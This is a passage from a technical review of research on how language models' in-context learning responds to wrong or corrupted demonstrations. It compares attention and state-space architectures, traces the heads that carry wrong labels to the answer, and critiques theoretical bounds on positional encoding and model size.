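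Li, Lu and colleagues studied classification tasks with two labels, in which one of two patterns in the input determined the label. Corrupted demonstrations also contained an extra pattern, or mark, and could have any label. The query was always clean. The researchers trained the models on prompts in which marked demonstrations had random labels, so training rewarded the models for ignoring those demonstrations.

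A one-layer linear transformer is guaranteed to answer accurately only if fewer than half the demonstrations are marked. The number of demonstrations it needs rises steeply near that limit, in proportion to $\alpha/(0.5-\alpha)^2$, where $\alpha$ is the marked share. Going from 40% to 49% multiplies this term by about 120. For Mamba, the guarantee can extend to almost any marked share if training included enough marked demonstrations, but Mamba needs larger batches and more training steps.

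In the main experiment, each prompt had 20 demonstrations, and 60% of them were marked during training. The test used new mixtures of the training marks, and the marked demonstrations had flipped labels, random labels or a single target label. Mamba's error stayed below 1% until close to 80% of the demonstrations were marked, which left about four clean ones. Linear attention had large errors whenever more than half were marked.

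Softmax attention did nearly as well as Mamba. The next table gives the accuracy of three-layer transformers with one head per layer when marked demonstrations appeared at random positions.

| Demonstrations marked | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 99.6 | 99.3 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 95.6 |
| Linear attention | 96.5 | 94.1 | 90.7 | 81.0 | 67.8 |

A softmax head can do much of what Mamba's gate does, because it can give a marked demonstration a very low score and hence almost no weight. Adding heads to linear attention did not provide the same benefit. With half the demonstrations marked, accuracy fell from 95.1% with two heads to 90.9% with four.

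The position of the marked demonstrations mattered more for Mamba than for softmax attention. With half of the demonstrations marked, a three-layer Mamba reached 99.7% accuracy when the marked ones were at random positions but only 82.7% when they were all next to the query. Softmax attention stayed at 99.3% in both cases. Mamba's gate gives more weight to recent demonstrations, and in the second case the clean ones were the furthest from the query. Using such prompts in the second half of training raised Mamba's accuracy on them to 95.5%, so most of this weakness was learned.

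On real text the advantage was smaller. Li, Lu and colleagues used film reviews and marked three-quarters of the eight demonstrations with the phrase "James Bond". When the marked demonstrations were at random positions, Mamba scored 73.9% and linear attention 70.0%.

All these results depend on a mark that resembles those seen in training. The guarantee for Mamba requires the new mark to contain a mixture of the old ones and to be at least as strong, so it does not cover an attacker who uses an unrelated phrase. A wrong label on an ordinary review has no mark, and the one-layer gate cannot detect it because each gate value depends on only one demonstration. In these tasks either label can belong to either pattern, so only a comparison with other demonstrations can reveal that a label is wrong.

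### A threshold that one wrong label can move

An experiment with unmarked errors gave a very different result for softmax attention. Le, Lok and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Decision-Stump Thresholds in Context*, studied prompts in which each input $X_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Its label $Y_i$ is 1 if the number is at or below a hidden threshold, and 0 otherwise. The model must estimate the threshold, and it uses a single softmax head with two trained weights, $\lambda$ and $\mu$:

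$$F=\frac{\sum_i X_i\,e^{\lambda Y_i+\mu X_i}}{\sum_i e^{\lambda Y_i+\mu X_i}}.$$

A positive $\lambda$ increases attention to inputs labelled 1, and a positive $\mu$ increases attention to large inputs. Le and colleagues prove that, from a suitable starting point, training first balances the two weights and then increases both. The head learns to select the largest input labelled 1. When all the labels are correct, this input is an excellent estimate, with a typical error of about $1/N$ for $N$ demonstrations.

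The researchers then took a trained head with $\mu=40$ and flipped each label in new prompts with 1% probability. The error became large and stayed large no matter how many demonstrations they added. But the head was robust to noise that affected only labels very close to the threshold, where selecting a wrong input changes the estimate very little.

Under the formula, a single flipped label can make the head fail. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a flip gives the input 0.9 the label 1. Its weight is then $e^{40\times0.4}$, or about nine million, times that of a correctly labelled input at 0.5, so the estimate jumps to about 0.9. The chance that at least one input above the threshold has the wrong label rises from about 39% with 100 demonstrations to over 99% with 1,000. Longer prompts therefore harm this head, whereas Anwar and colleagues found that length hardly mattered when the corrupted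 share of a prompt was fixed.

A smaller $\mu$ would make the head more tolerant of flipped labels but less accurate on clean prompts, where its bias is about $1/\mu$. At $\mu=9.2$ the bias is already 0.11, and in a very long prompt flipped inputs would still receive about half of the attention that goes to inputs labelled 1. Choosing the threshold that misclassifies the fewest demonstrations would work well even when 1% of the labels are flipped, but this head cannot implement that rule. The trade-off therefore comes from the architecture of this very small model. A transformer with more heads and layers might avoid it, and training on prompts with wrong labels would favour solutions that do.

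### Transformers compared with other language models

If attention were the main cause of the weakness, pretrained models without it should be less affected by wrong labels. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, compared seven models of about 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Three were transformers (Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5), two were state-space models (Mamba and Mamba2), and two were hybrids that combine attention with state-space layers (Hymba and Zamba2). The prompts had 4 to 32 demonstrations, and the share that were correct ranged from none to all.

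On 16 text-understanding datasets, including sentiment and hate speech, extra demonstrations lowered performance when at most a quarter of the labels were correct. When three-quarters were correct, extra demonstrations helped the transformers, Mamba and Hymba, but not Mamba2 or Zamba2. Those two gained little even from entirely correct demonstrations, yet did much worse when all the labels were wrong. The models without attention were therefore no more robust to wrong labels than the others.

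In a separate test, Wang and colleagues replaced the labels consistently in both the demonstrations and the expected answers. All seven models could learn the new rule, and the transformers gained the most from extra demonstrations. The test measures the ability to follow a changed rule, not resistance to errors. The models differ in training data, so small differences between their results may not be due to architecture.

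These results suggest that sensitivity to ordinary wrong labels is not specific to transformers. Softmax attention is especially vulnerable to a corrupted demonstration that matches the query too well, while Mamba is especially vulnerable to corrupted demonstrations that come last. Hybrids may share softmax attention's vulnerability, since Wang and colleagues found that the attention layers did most of the in-context learning in both hybrids. None of these studies tested a large hybrid such as Kimi K3 with corrupted demonstrations.

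## Which attention heads and positions carry wrong examples to the answer

A softmax head can give nearly all its attention to one corrupted demonstration, but a language model has hundreds of heads. To trace which of them carry a wrong label to the final position, researchers have edited prompts, moved internal vectors from one prompt to another, and switched heads off. In the best-mapped case, the same heads carry both wrong and correct labels, so removing them also damages in-context learning.

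### Induction heads

An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. If "Marie Curie" appeared earlier and "Marie" appears again, the head raises the probability of "Curie". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two heads in different layers produce this behaviour. The first head copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of "Curie" also records that "Marie" came before it. The induction head, in a later layer, attends to a position whose record matches the current token and copies the token at that position.

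The induction mechanism needs two layers, so results for one-layer transformers, including the proof that one demonstration can set the output, do not apply to it. An induction head copies earlier text whether or not that text is correct. If the earlier text contained "Marie Cruie", the head would raise the probability of "Cruie" the next time "Marie" appeared.

Exact matching helps little in a film-review prompt because the query is usually a new sentence. Olsson and colleagues suggest that larger models have looser induction heads that match similar items, and that such heads may account for most in-context learning. Switching off induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning in small attention-only models, but the evidence for large models was mainly correlational. The study measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th,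 which is a broader ability than learning from labelled demonstrations.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) distinguishes induction heads from function-vector heads, which carry a compact description of the task to the query. The two groups overlap little. The paper concludes from removal experiments that function-vector heads drive in-context learning.

### How the model stores and retrieves labels

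Gao and Gao worked out how such parts fit together in three base models, Qwen3 4B, SmolLM3 3B and Llama 3.2 3B. Their prompts contained up to twelve short sentences, each followed by an arbitrary label. For example, complaints might have the label "bar" and compliments the label "foo". The models find the label for a new sentence in four steps:

1. In the middle layers, about twenty heads attend from each label token back to the sentence before it. They add the sentence's class (complaint or compliment) to the label token's residual stream, which then holds both the class and the label.
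2. At the final position, other heads work out the class of the query.
3. In the upper layers, about ninety heads compare the query's class with the classes stored at the label tokens. They attend most to the tokens that match and copy their labels. Gao and Gao call these heads readers.
4. Later layers turn the copied labels into probabilities for the answer. About two dozen heads, the brakes, push against the label that appeared most recently.

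Swapping the two labels throughout a prompt changed the answer mainly through the value vectors at the label tokens. Changing a sentence but keeping its label affected the answer through the key vectors instead. The attention heads that read these tokens therefore match on the sentence's class and copy the label.

The reader heads also depend on a signal that a label has appeared more than once in the prompt. Without it, they attend mostly to the attention sink at the start of the prompt and copy little. Qwen gave the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, so no label repeated, and 96% of the time with six. A small transformer that Gao and Gao trained from scratch developed this signal only when its training penalised copying from prompts without repeated labels.

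### Following one wrong label

Suppose one complaint in the prompt is mislabeled "foo" instead of "bar". The middle-layer heads store the class "complaint" at that "foo" token, as they would at a correct label. No part of the circuit compares the label with the other demonstrations to see whether it is consistent with them. The repetition signal stays on because both labels still occur several times.

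If the query is a complaint, the reader heads match it to all the stored complaints and copy "foo" from the wrong one along with "bar" from the others. If the query is a compliment, the wrong demonstration doesn't match, and the reader heads attend to it only weakly. A wrong label should therefore mostly harm queries of the same class as the sentence it labels.

Gao and Gao created a wrong demonstration by replacing one of six sentences with one from the other class and keeping the original label. They measured the effect on the natural log of the odds in favour of the correct label, in nats. In Qwen, the wrong demonstration lowered the log odds by 2.87 nats, which divides the odds by about 18. Substituting a different sentence of the same class barely changed them. The effect was much smaller in the other models, at 0.23 nats in Llama and 0.33 in SmolLM3. A later experiment with the same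 kind of swap found 0.9 to 1.9 nats in Llama, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the prompts.

The circuit also helps explain why a large majority of correct demonstrations offers so little protection. One Qwen reader put 18% of its attention on matching labels when there were six of them and 19% when there were nine. Adding demonstrations splits a nearly fixed amount of attention into smaller portions, so the share of matching labels that are correct matters much more than their number.

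If the readers attended equally to eight matching labels, seven correct and one wrong, they would push towards the correct label with 75% of their usual strength. That strength is modest. With twelve correct demonstrations and arbitrary labels, Qwen favoured the right answer by 0.7 to 1.6 nats (odds between 2:1 and 5:1), far less than the earlier Bayesian calculation would justify.

If the demonstrations shared attention equally, the correct label would still be ahead, so equal sharing can't explain wrong answers by itself. Some wrong demonstrations must receive more than an equal share, or other parts of the model must add to their effect.

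A wrong label reaches the answer through many readers that each contribute weakly, so switching off one or two heads would not stop it. Removing one head changed Qwen's preference by at most 0.14 nats, while removing twenty readers together lowered it by 0.74 nats. Gao and Gao also copied the output of twenty readers from an altered prompt into the original one. This reproduced about 60% of the difference between the two prompts in Qwen, about half in Llama and all of it in SmolLM3.

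When the labels are meaningful words, such as "animal" and "food", prior knowledge also affects the answer, through a separate route. Gao and Gao found that the demonstrations contributed about 2.7 to 2.9 nats in the three models, and the meaning of the words about 2.2 to 2.7. The contribution from meaning lay largely outside the circuit, so it would remain if the readers were removed.

### False demonstrations and the late layers

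Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) provided the first detailed evidence on this route in *Overthinking the Truth*. They gave eleven models, including GPT-J and Llama 2 7B, up to 40 demonstrations from 14 text-classification datasets. In the false prompts, every class consistently had another class's label. They then used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream after each layer, to see what the model would answer if it stopped at that layer.

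In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with correct and false demonstrations. The two accuracies then diverged sharply at what Halawi and colleagues call the critical layers. In GPT-J, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After that, accuracy kept rising with correct demonstrations and fell with false ones. By the end of the network, the gap in GPT-J was 28 percentage points when all the labels were false and 12 when half were.

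To find out which parts caused the drop, the researchers switched off either the attention heads or the feed-forward networks in the late layers. The table gives average accuracy over the 14 datasets.

| Model | False labels, full model | No late heads | No late feed-forward networks | Correct labels, full model | No late heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 42.0 | 46.1 | 42.9 | 54.2 | 54.1 |
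| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.6 | 38.0 | 65.5 | 64.5 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 61.7 | 60.9 |

Removing the late heads helped GPT-J a lot and GPT-2 XL somewhat, but it did not help GPT-NeoX, the largest of the three.

Halawi and colleagues then looked for individual heads in GPT-J. They scored each head by how much more attention it gave to labels that followed inputs of the query's class than to other labels. They chose the five highest-scoring heads, about 1% of the total, using only a toy dataset of plants, sports and animals. Zeroing these heads' outputs narrowed the gap between correct and false prompts by an average of 38.9% on the 14 real datasets, with only a small loss on correct prompts. Removing five random heads had little effect. When only half the labels were false, removing the chosen heads narrowed the gap by about 15%.

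Halawi and colleagues call these "false induction heads" and suggest that the late layers encode whether each demonstration is correct. The circuit that Gao and Gao later described works without that information. Its readers copy the label from any demonstration of the matching class, so the answer is false when the label is false.

The high accuracy of the early layers probably comes from prior knowledge. When Halawi and colleagues replaced the film-review labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B", which don't indicate sentiment on their own, stopping early was no longer more accurate than guessing. Removing the late heads therefore seems to make the model more like the prior-only learner described earlier.

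### Heads that respond to a conflicting rule

Jiao and colleagues avoided this complication by using tasks with unknown arithmetic symbols and invented words, which prior knowledge could not solve. The prompts asked for step-by-step work, and the Qwen3 models ran in thinking mode, but writing out their reasoning did not protect these small models from a single wrong demonstration.

The researchers first trained simple classifiers to detect each rule in the models' internal vectors. When one of the four demonstrations was wrong, the classifiers detected both the correct and the wrong rule from the early-to-middle layers onwards, but a preference for one rule appeared only in the late layers. In the logit-lens results that the paper highlights, one wrong demonstration lowered the final probability of the correct rule from 0.53 to 0.39 and raised that of the wrong rule from zero to 0.22. The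 correct rule was then less than twice as probable as the wrong one, although three times as many demonstrations supported it.

Jiao and colleagues then defined two kinds of head. "Vulnerability heads" attend strongly to a particular demonstration and change their output a lot when it is wrong. For each head and demonstration, the researchers took $A$, the average attention from the last token before the answer to the tokens of that demonstration, and multiplied it by the relative change in the head's output $o$:

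$$\text{vulnerability}=A\times\frac{\lVert o_{\text{corrupt}}-o_{\text{clean}}\rVert}{\lVert o_{\text{clean}}\rVert}.$$

In Qwen3 4B, these heads were mostly in the early and middle layers. "Susceptible heads" were mostly in the late layers. The researchers found them by measuring how strongly each head's output favoured the correct rule over the wrong one, and how much this preference fell when one demonstration was corrupted.

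The next table shows the relative change in accuracy on corrupted arithmetic prompts when the researchers masked 5, 8 or 10 heads of each kind.

| Model | Vulnerability heads (5 / 8 / 10) | Susceptible heads (5 / 8 / 10) | Random heads (5 / 8 / 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | +1.6 / +4.9 / +8.5% | +10.3 / +8.4 / +8.2% | −0.9 / −2.3 / −4.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0 / +11.1 / +8.2% | +0.9 / +4.3 / +1.3% | −0.7 / −2.2 / −4.4% |
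| Qwen3 4B | +1.9 / +0.9 / +1.6% | +1.6 / +1.9 / +1.9% | −0.4 / −2.1 / −4.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +3.9 / +4.6 / +2.0% | +1.3 / +2.0 / +1.4% | −0.9 / −2.6 / −4.9% |

Jiao and colleagues summarise this as an improvement of over 10%, but only two of the 24 results for the chosen heads exceed that figure. The gains are relative, so an 11% gain would raise an accuracy of 60% to about 67%. In Qwen3 4B, no gain reached 2%. The chosen heads still did better than random ones in nearly every case, which is good evidence that at least some of them contribute to the errors.

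The late heads seem to play a role in more than one task. In Qwen3 4B, ten of the twenty most susceptible heads were the same for arithmetic and for invented words, compared with four of the top twenty vulnerability heads. Masking the susceptible heads found with invented words improved arithmetic by an average of 3.8% across the models.

### The cost on clean prompts

Masking heads is useful as a defence only if the model still learns from correct demonstrations. In GPT-J, removing all the late heads lowered accuracy on correct prompts by about one percentage point, but the model could answer many of those queries from prior knowledge.

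Removing these heads does much more harm when the model needs the demonstrations. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment with artificial token sequences that a model could predict only from the prompt. Switching off all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance and severely impaired one with 3 billion. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. Likewise, when Gao and Gao removed twenty readers, Qwen lost 0.74 nats, which was close to its entire preference for the right label on those clean prompts.

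Jiao and colleagues do not report how masking affects clean prompts. A head that uses the demonstrations properly should change its output when one of them changes, so a high vulnerability score can identify a head that the model depends on. Qwen3 4B answered 99 to 100% of the clean arithmetic prompts correctly, so even a small loss there could outweigh a gain of less than 2% on corrupted ones.

### What removing a head can show

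If accuracy falls when someone removes a head, the head matters for the task, but its role could still be something other than the proposed one. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested four kinds of evidence separately:

- Necessity: removing the head damages performance on the task.
- Decodability: a simple classifier can identify the task from the head's output.
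- Repair: restoring the head's normal output in the same prompt undoes the damage.
- Transfer: moving the head's output from, say, an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt makes the model add.

Quirke tested three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. One head in Qwen2.5 7B looked like a component that selects the operation in problems about clock times. It belonged to a set of five heads whose removal damaged performance, and restoring its output within the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Moving its output from an addition problem to a subtraction problem raised the score of the addition answer by 1.21 nats. But output from a prompt that called for the same operation as the target problem raised that score by 1.34 nats. The head was carrying general information about the prompt, which the first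 three tests had not shown.

None of the heads tested passed the transfer test. Quirke ran the full test on only about 8 of the 15 model-task combinations, and does not treat the failures as proof that the heads lack the proposed roles. In a check with a known task vector, the method raised success from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but it could not override an explicit instruction to do the opposite. The study did not use labelled demonstrations.

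By this standard, the removal evidence does not fully support the names "false induction head" and "susceptible head". Halawi and colleagues added a useful check by measuring what their five heads wrote directly, which favoured the false label. Jiao and colleagues measured their heads at one token before the answer, but the models could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning before they finished, and masking may have affected any part of it.

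Gao and Gao have the strongest evidence, because they moved head outputs between prompts and compared the results with those from random heads. Their paired prompts differed in only one sentence, so the heads did not have to work in a new context, as they did in Quirke's transfer test. But the experiment directly tests whether these heads carry the effect of a changed demonstration.

The way researchers switch heads off also affects the result. Halawi and colleagues set outputs to zero, which they note can give later layers vectors unlike any those layers normally receive. Gao and Gao used average outputs instead and found the choice of average crucial. When they kept only the heads in their circuit and replaced the other heads' outputs with averages from ordinary text, the model did no better than with a random set of heads. With averages from closely matched prompts, a slightly larger version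 of the circuit kept about 60% of the model's preference for the right answer.

### Order, recency and the causal mask

The order of the demonstrations often affects the answer, although it should not matter in any of these tasks. One possible cause is the causal mask. Suppose four tokens pass through two attention layers without a residual stream, and every position attends equally to itself and all earlier positions. At the final position, the first token then has 52% of the total weight and the fourth has 6%, because the first layer includes the first token in the averages at all four positions but the fourth token only in the average at its own.

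This calculation shows that the mask can favour early demonstrations without any other information about position. Trained weights can offset or reverse the effect. In Qwen, Gao and Gao found that the readers favoured recent labels, with scores rising by 0.5 to 0.85 nats from the first label to the last. That rise alone would give the last label about 1.6 to 2.3 times as much attention as the first.

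If four matching labels, one of them wrong, were spread evenly over the larger of these ranges, a wrong label in first place would receive 16% of the attention and reduce the readers' push towards the correct answer to 69% of its usual strength. In last place, it would receive 36% of the attention and reduce the push to 27%.

The brakes counteract this bias. When Gao and Gao removed them, Qwen's preference for the correct label nearly tripled on average, but the model also tended to favour whichever label came last. With the brakes in place, order had no effect on average across prompts. On half the prompts, though, reshuffling the demonstrations changed the preference by more than one nat, which can be enough to change the answer. An attacker who can try several orders may therefore find a harmful one without changing any text.

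Training on longer prompts did not strengthen the brakes. Gao and Gao fine-tuned one copy of Qwen on prompts with many demonstrations and another on prompts with few. After 400 steps, removing the brakes had about the same effect in both.

A preference for recent labels would also fit Liu's results with one-sided labels. When Jiao and colleagues masked vulnerability heads, the variance in damage across positions fell by 12 to 22%, so most of the variation had other causes.

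### A bound for trainable positional encodings

Most transformers also receive explicit information about position, called a positional encoding. One method adds a trainable vector for each position to the token vectors. Another, rotary encoding, has no trainable parameters and rotates the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on position. *Impact of Positional Encoding* (He and Xing, 2026) studied how a trainable encoding affects the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's error on new prompts and its error on its training prompts.

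They analysed a one-layer softmax transformer on regression with a hidden rule. With $m$ training prompts, $t$ demonstrations per prompt and inputs of $d$ numbers, they derive a bound on the model's complexity, which in turn limits the gap. Apart from constant factors, it is

$$\frac{K\sqrt{\log t}}{\sqrt{mt}}+\frac{C\sqrt d}{\sqrt m}.$$

$K$ depends on the model, and $C$ limits how much the encoding can change the rule the model applies to the query. Without an encoding, the second term disappears. More demonstrations reduce the first term but not the second.

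In the adversarial version, an attacker can change the inputs of the demonstrations and the query by a total distance of $\varepsilon$ but can't change the labels. The bound becomes

$$L\left[\Phi\,\frac{K\sqrt{\log t}}{\sqrt{mt}}+\frac{C(\sqrt d+\varepsilon)}{\sqrt m}\right],\qquad \Phi=\frac{1}{1-\sqrt{d/t}-\varepsilon/\sqrt t},$$

where $L$ also increases with $\varepsilon$. For $d=5$ and $\varepsilon=2$, $\Phi$ is about 19 with 20 demonstrations and 1.7 with 100. Longer prompts help here because the attacker's total budget is fixed. If the budget grew in proportion to $\sqrt t$, which would allow the same typical change to every demonstration, the term $\varepsilon/\sqrt t$ would stay constant. Anwar and colleagues found a similar difference between altering a fixed number and a fixed share of demonstrations.

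The theorem gives upper limits on the gap, and a model with a higher limit need not have a larger gap, so it does not prove He and Xing's conclusion that positional encoding makes transformers more vulnerable. In the proof, He and Xing also assume that the encoding's effect is bounded by $C$ and add that effect as an extra term.

The direct evidence comes from simulations of a one-layer model with five-dimensional inputs and 309 training prompts. Averaged over six runs, the gap was larger with a trainable positional encoding than with none at every prompt length, with or without an attack. Rotary encoding gave about the same gap as no encoding. The Qwen3 and Llama 3 models in the head studies use rotary encoding, so this result does not explain why the position of a wrong demonstration matters in those models.

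## Model size: two theories that disagree

Larger language models usually have longer internal vectors, more attention heads and more layers, and each of these could change how a model responds to wrong demonstrations. Two papers use the mathematics of linear attention to derive the effect of size, and they reach opposite conclusions. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, conclude that noise misleads larger models more easily. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, conclude that larger models tolerate more disruption.

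### Rank as a measure of size

Shi and colleagues study a one-layer, single-head linear transformer on regression with a hidden rule $w$. After training, its prediction is the average of $y_i\,(x_i\cdot U\,x_{\text{query}})$ over the $M$ demonstrations, which is the earlier formula for linear attention with a matrix $U$ in place of $A$. The matrix $U$ is the product of the key and query matrices. If the key vectors have $r$ entries, $U$ has rank at most $r$, so it can respond to at most $r$ independent directions of the input. Shi and colleagues use $r$, which is called the head dimension in a transformer, as the size of the model.

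Here some directions of the input vary more than others, whereas in the earlier examples they all varied equally. Shi and colleagues compare the directions that vary most to informative words such as "positive" and "negative", and those that vary least to words such as "even" and "just". They prove that the best model of rank $r$ uses only the $r$ directions with the largest variance. A higher-rank model treats those directions the same way and also uses some with less variance.

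### The cost of extra directions

Suppose the labels in a test task depend only on the $r$ strongest directions. A small model of rank $r$ and a large one of rank $r'$ both use these directions, but the large one also uses $r'-r$ directions that don't affect the labels.

The model judges how much a direction matters by multiplying each label by the input's value in that direction and averaging over the demonstrations. For an irrelevant direction the true average is zero, but in a short prompt chance moves it away from zero. Each irrelevant direction therefore adds about $(S+\sigma^2)/M$ to the squared error, where $S$ is the variance of the correct labels and $\sigma^2$ the variance of random noise added to them. The difference between the two models is

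$$\text{error}_{r'}-\text{error}_{r}\approx\frac{r'-r}{M}\,(S+\sigma^2).$$

The approximation assumes long training prompts. In the exact formula, each direction's contribution also has a factor below one.

The table shows the squared errors for $r=4$, $r'=12$ and $S=1$.

| Demonstrations | Noise variance | Rank 4 | Rank 12 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.56 | 1.56 | 1.00 |
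| 160 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

With 16 noisy demonstrations, the larger model does worse than always predicting zero, which would give an error of 1. With 160, the difference shrinks to a tenth.

The larger model uses the extra directions because they mattered in training, where the hidden rules involved every direction. They do harm only when the test task is narrower than the training tasks. If the test task depends on some of them, the larger model can have the lower error. Suppose directions 5 to 12 carry 30% of the signal. By the same approximation, the rank-12 model then has the lower error with 28 or more demonstrations if the labels are clean, and with 55 or more if the noise has variance 1.

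A low rank can also make the task impossible. *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025) reports that six-layer transformers with eight heads failed at in-context regression unless the head dimension was close to the number of inputs.

### Head count in the parity model

Shi and colleagues' second model classifies inputs with $d$ features, each equal to +1 or −1. The label is the product of two of the features, and the model has to infer from the demonstrations which two. This task is a form of parity, and no linear rule can solve it. Most training tasks use two of $k$ important features, and a few use others. The relevant features correlate slightly with the label, so the model can find them by averaging the product of each feature and the label.

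Here, model size means the number of attention heads. Shi and colleagues prove that the best model with $2(\log_2 k+1)$ heads covers only the important features, while the best one with $2(\log_2 d+1)$ heads covers them all. With 4 important features out of 64, the models have 6 and 14 heads. On a task that uses important features, both find the signal, but the smaller one picks up only three-sevenths as much random variation from the inputs, measured by mean square. The theorem describes the best possible weights and does not show that training finds them.

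More attention heads do not always make a model more sensitive to noise. Cui, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Superiority of Multi-Head Attention in In-Context Linear Regression*, analysed softmax attention and found that several heads generally had a lower error than one, including when the labels were noisy. The error fell in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations with either one head or several, but it was smaller by a constant factor with several.

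### Tests on Llama models

Shi and colleagues tested their explanation on Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They used prompts of 16 demonstrations from five text-classification datasets and flipped a growing share of the labels. Larger models were more accurate when the labels were correct, but they lost more accuracy as more labels were flipped. The small models' accuracy stayed roughly flat and seldom fell below chance. The pattern appeared in both base and chat models.

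These results match those of Wei and colleagues on other model families, but they do not test the effect of rank, because the Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all have a head dimension of 128. The models differ in their numbers of heads and layers, among other things.

A further experiment compared attention in Llama 2 13B and 70B. The researchers added an irrelevant sentence from a set of maths problems to film reviews, then measured the final-layer attention between the label and each part of the text. Over 100 prompts, the 13B model attended mainly to the review, while the 70B model attended to both parts. This fits the idea that larger models take in more features. But attention in one layer does not show whether the irrelevant sentence changed the answer, and two models are too few to establish a trend.

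### What the two models predict for flipped labels

Shi and colleagues interpret a larger share of flipped labels as a larger noise variance $\sigma^2$. But their noise averages to zero, so the average label stays correct. Flipping a share $f$ of the labels instead multiplies the average signal by $1-2f$, which is negative once more than half are flipped.

In the linear model, the prediction is a sum in which each term contains one label, so changing every $y_i$ to $-y_i$ changes $\hat y$ to $-\hat y$ whatever the rank, and models of every size follow the reversed rule completely. If the sign of the output is the predicted class, a model with 90% accuracy drops to 10% and one with 70% drops to 30%. In the special case where the small model is more accurate with correct labels, it is therefore less accurate with flipped ones, which is the opposite of the Llama result.

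The parity model does the reverse. In the optimal solution, the heads come in pairs with the same output weight $a$ and opposite attention matrices. If one head in a pair computes $z$, the other computes $-z$. Each result then passes through a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so the pair contributes

$$a\max(0,z)+a\max(0,-z)=a\,|z|.$$

Flipping every label turns $z$ into $-z$ and leaves $|z|$ unchanged. The solutions for the smaller and the larger model both consist entirely of such pairs, so neither model's answer changes. Each model uses the demonstrations only to identify which two features matter, and its weights determine which label goes with which product. The correlation between features and labels disappears when half the labels are wrong and returns when all of them are, so accuracy should fall to chance and then recover. In the flipping experiments,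 the language models' accuracy did not recover.

Neither model explains why small language models ignore flipped labels while large ones follow them. The linear model follows them at every size, and the parity model ignores them at both sizes. To explain the difference, a model would need prior knowledge that competes with the demonstrations, and the balance between the two would have to change with size. The linear model has no such prior knowledge, because $w$ and $-w$ are equally likely in its training. Shi and colleagues' result for random noise still holds.

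### A bound that improves with head dimension

Zhang and colleagues also analyse one-layer linear attention on regression, but with several heads. In their theory, an adversary changes the distribution from which the hidden rules come, for example by moving its centre or making the rules larger. They measure the change with the Wasserstein distance $\rho$, which is roughly how far the adversary must move a typical hidden vector. Their bound on the average error under the worst change of size $\rho$ is

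$$\text{worst-case error}\le L+C_1\,\rho\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}+C_2\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt N}+O\!\left(\frac1N\right).$$

$L$ is the error without the change, $d$ the number of inputs, $m$ the head dimension and $N$ the number of demonstrations. $C_1$ and $C_2$ do not depend on $m$, $N$ or $\rho$.

Zhang and colleagues derive two rules from this bound. The shift a model can tolerate grows at least as fast as $\sqrt m$, so quadrupling the head dimension $m$ at least doubles it. The number of extra demonstrations needed to keep the error constant grows as $\rho^2$.

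Their synthetic tests seem to agree with both rules. Across head dimensions $m$ from 4 to 1,024, the tolerated shift grew as $m^{0.453}$, close to the predicted square root. The number of extra demonstrations rose with $\rho^2$, 44% more slowly at $m=256$ than at $m=16$.

### Problems in the proof

The factor $\sqrt{d/m}$ is supposed to come from a lemma about how much the prediction changes when the hidden rule changes. For long prompts, the lemma bounds this sensitivity by approximately

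$$\lVert x_{\text{query}}\rVert\cdot\frac{1}{1+\lambda/N},$$

where $\lambda$ depends on the label noise and on how widely the hidden rules vary. The head dimension does not appear in it. It enters only in the appendix, through what the paper calls "scaling assumptions". Zhang and colleagues have therefore assumed, and not proved, that larger heads make the model less sensitive.

Low sensitivity of this kind is also a questionable goal. When the hidden rule changes, the right answer changes too, so a model that learns from its demonstrations should change its prediction. A model that ignored its demonstrations and predicted from its prior alone would have zero sensitivity.

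Another problem concerns ridge regression, a version of least squares that penalises large weights. The proof assumes that the trained transformer carries it out exactly. With the demonstrations' inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$, ridge regression estimates the hidden rule as

$$(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y.$$

The inverse in this formula depends on the prompt, but a one-layer linear transformer uses the same matrix $U$ for every prompt. The transformer takes one gradient step towards the ridge solution, and the appendix treats the result of that step as the ridge solution itself.

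The difference is large even in a simple case. With 20 inputs and 40 demonstrations without noise, least squares (ridge regression with no penalty) recovers any hidden vector $w$ exactly, so no shift can raise its error. The best one-layer linear transformer has an expected squared error of about $0.34\lVert w\rVert^2$, which averages 6.9 when the entries of $w$ are standard normal. A shift of $\rho=1$ can lengthen every hidden vector by 22%, which raises the average error by 3.4, to 10.3. With the constants from the paper's numerical check, the bound on this increase at $m=256$ is less than 0.5, apart from an unspecified term of order $1/N$.

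With 20 inputs, the rank of $U$ cannot exceed 20, so raising the head dimension above 20 does not change which predictions the attention layer can make and cannot reduce this error. The synthetic tests normally used 20 inputs. Any gain they show between head dimensions of 64 and 1,024 must therefore come from something other than what the layer can compute.

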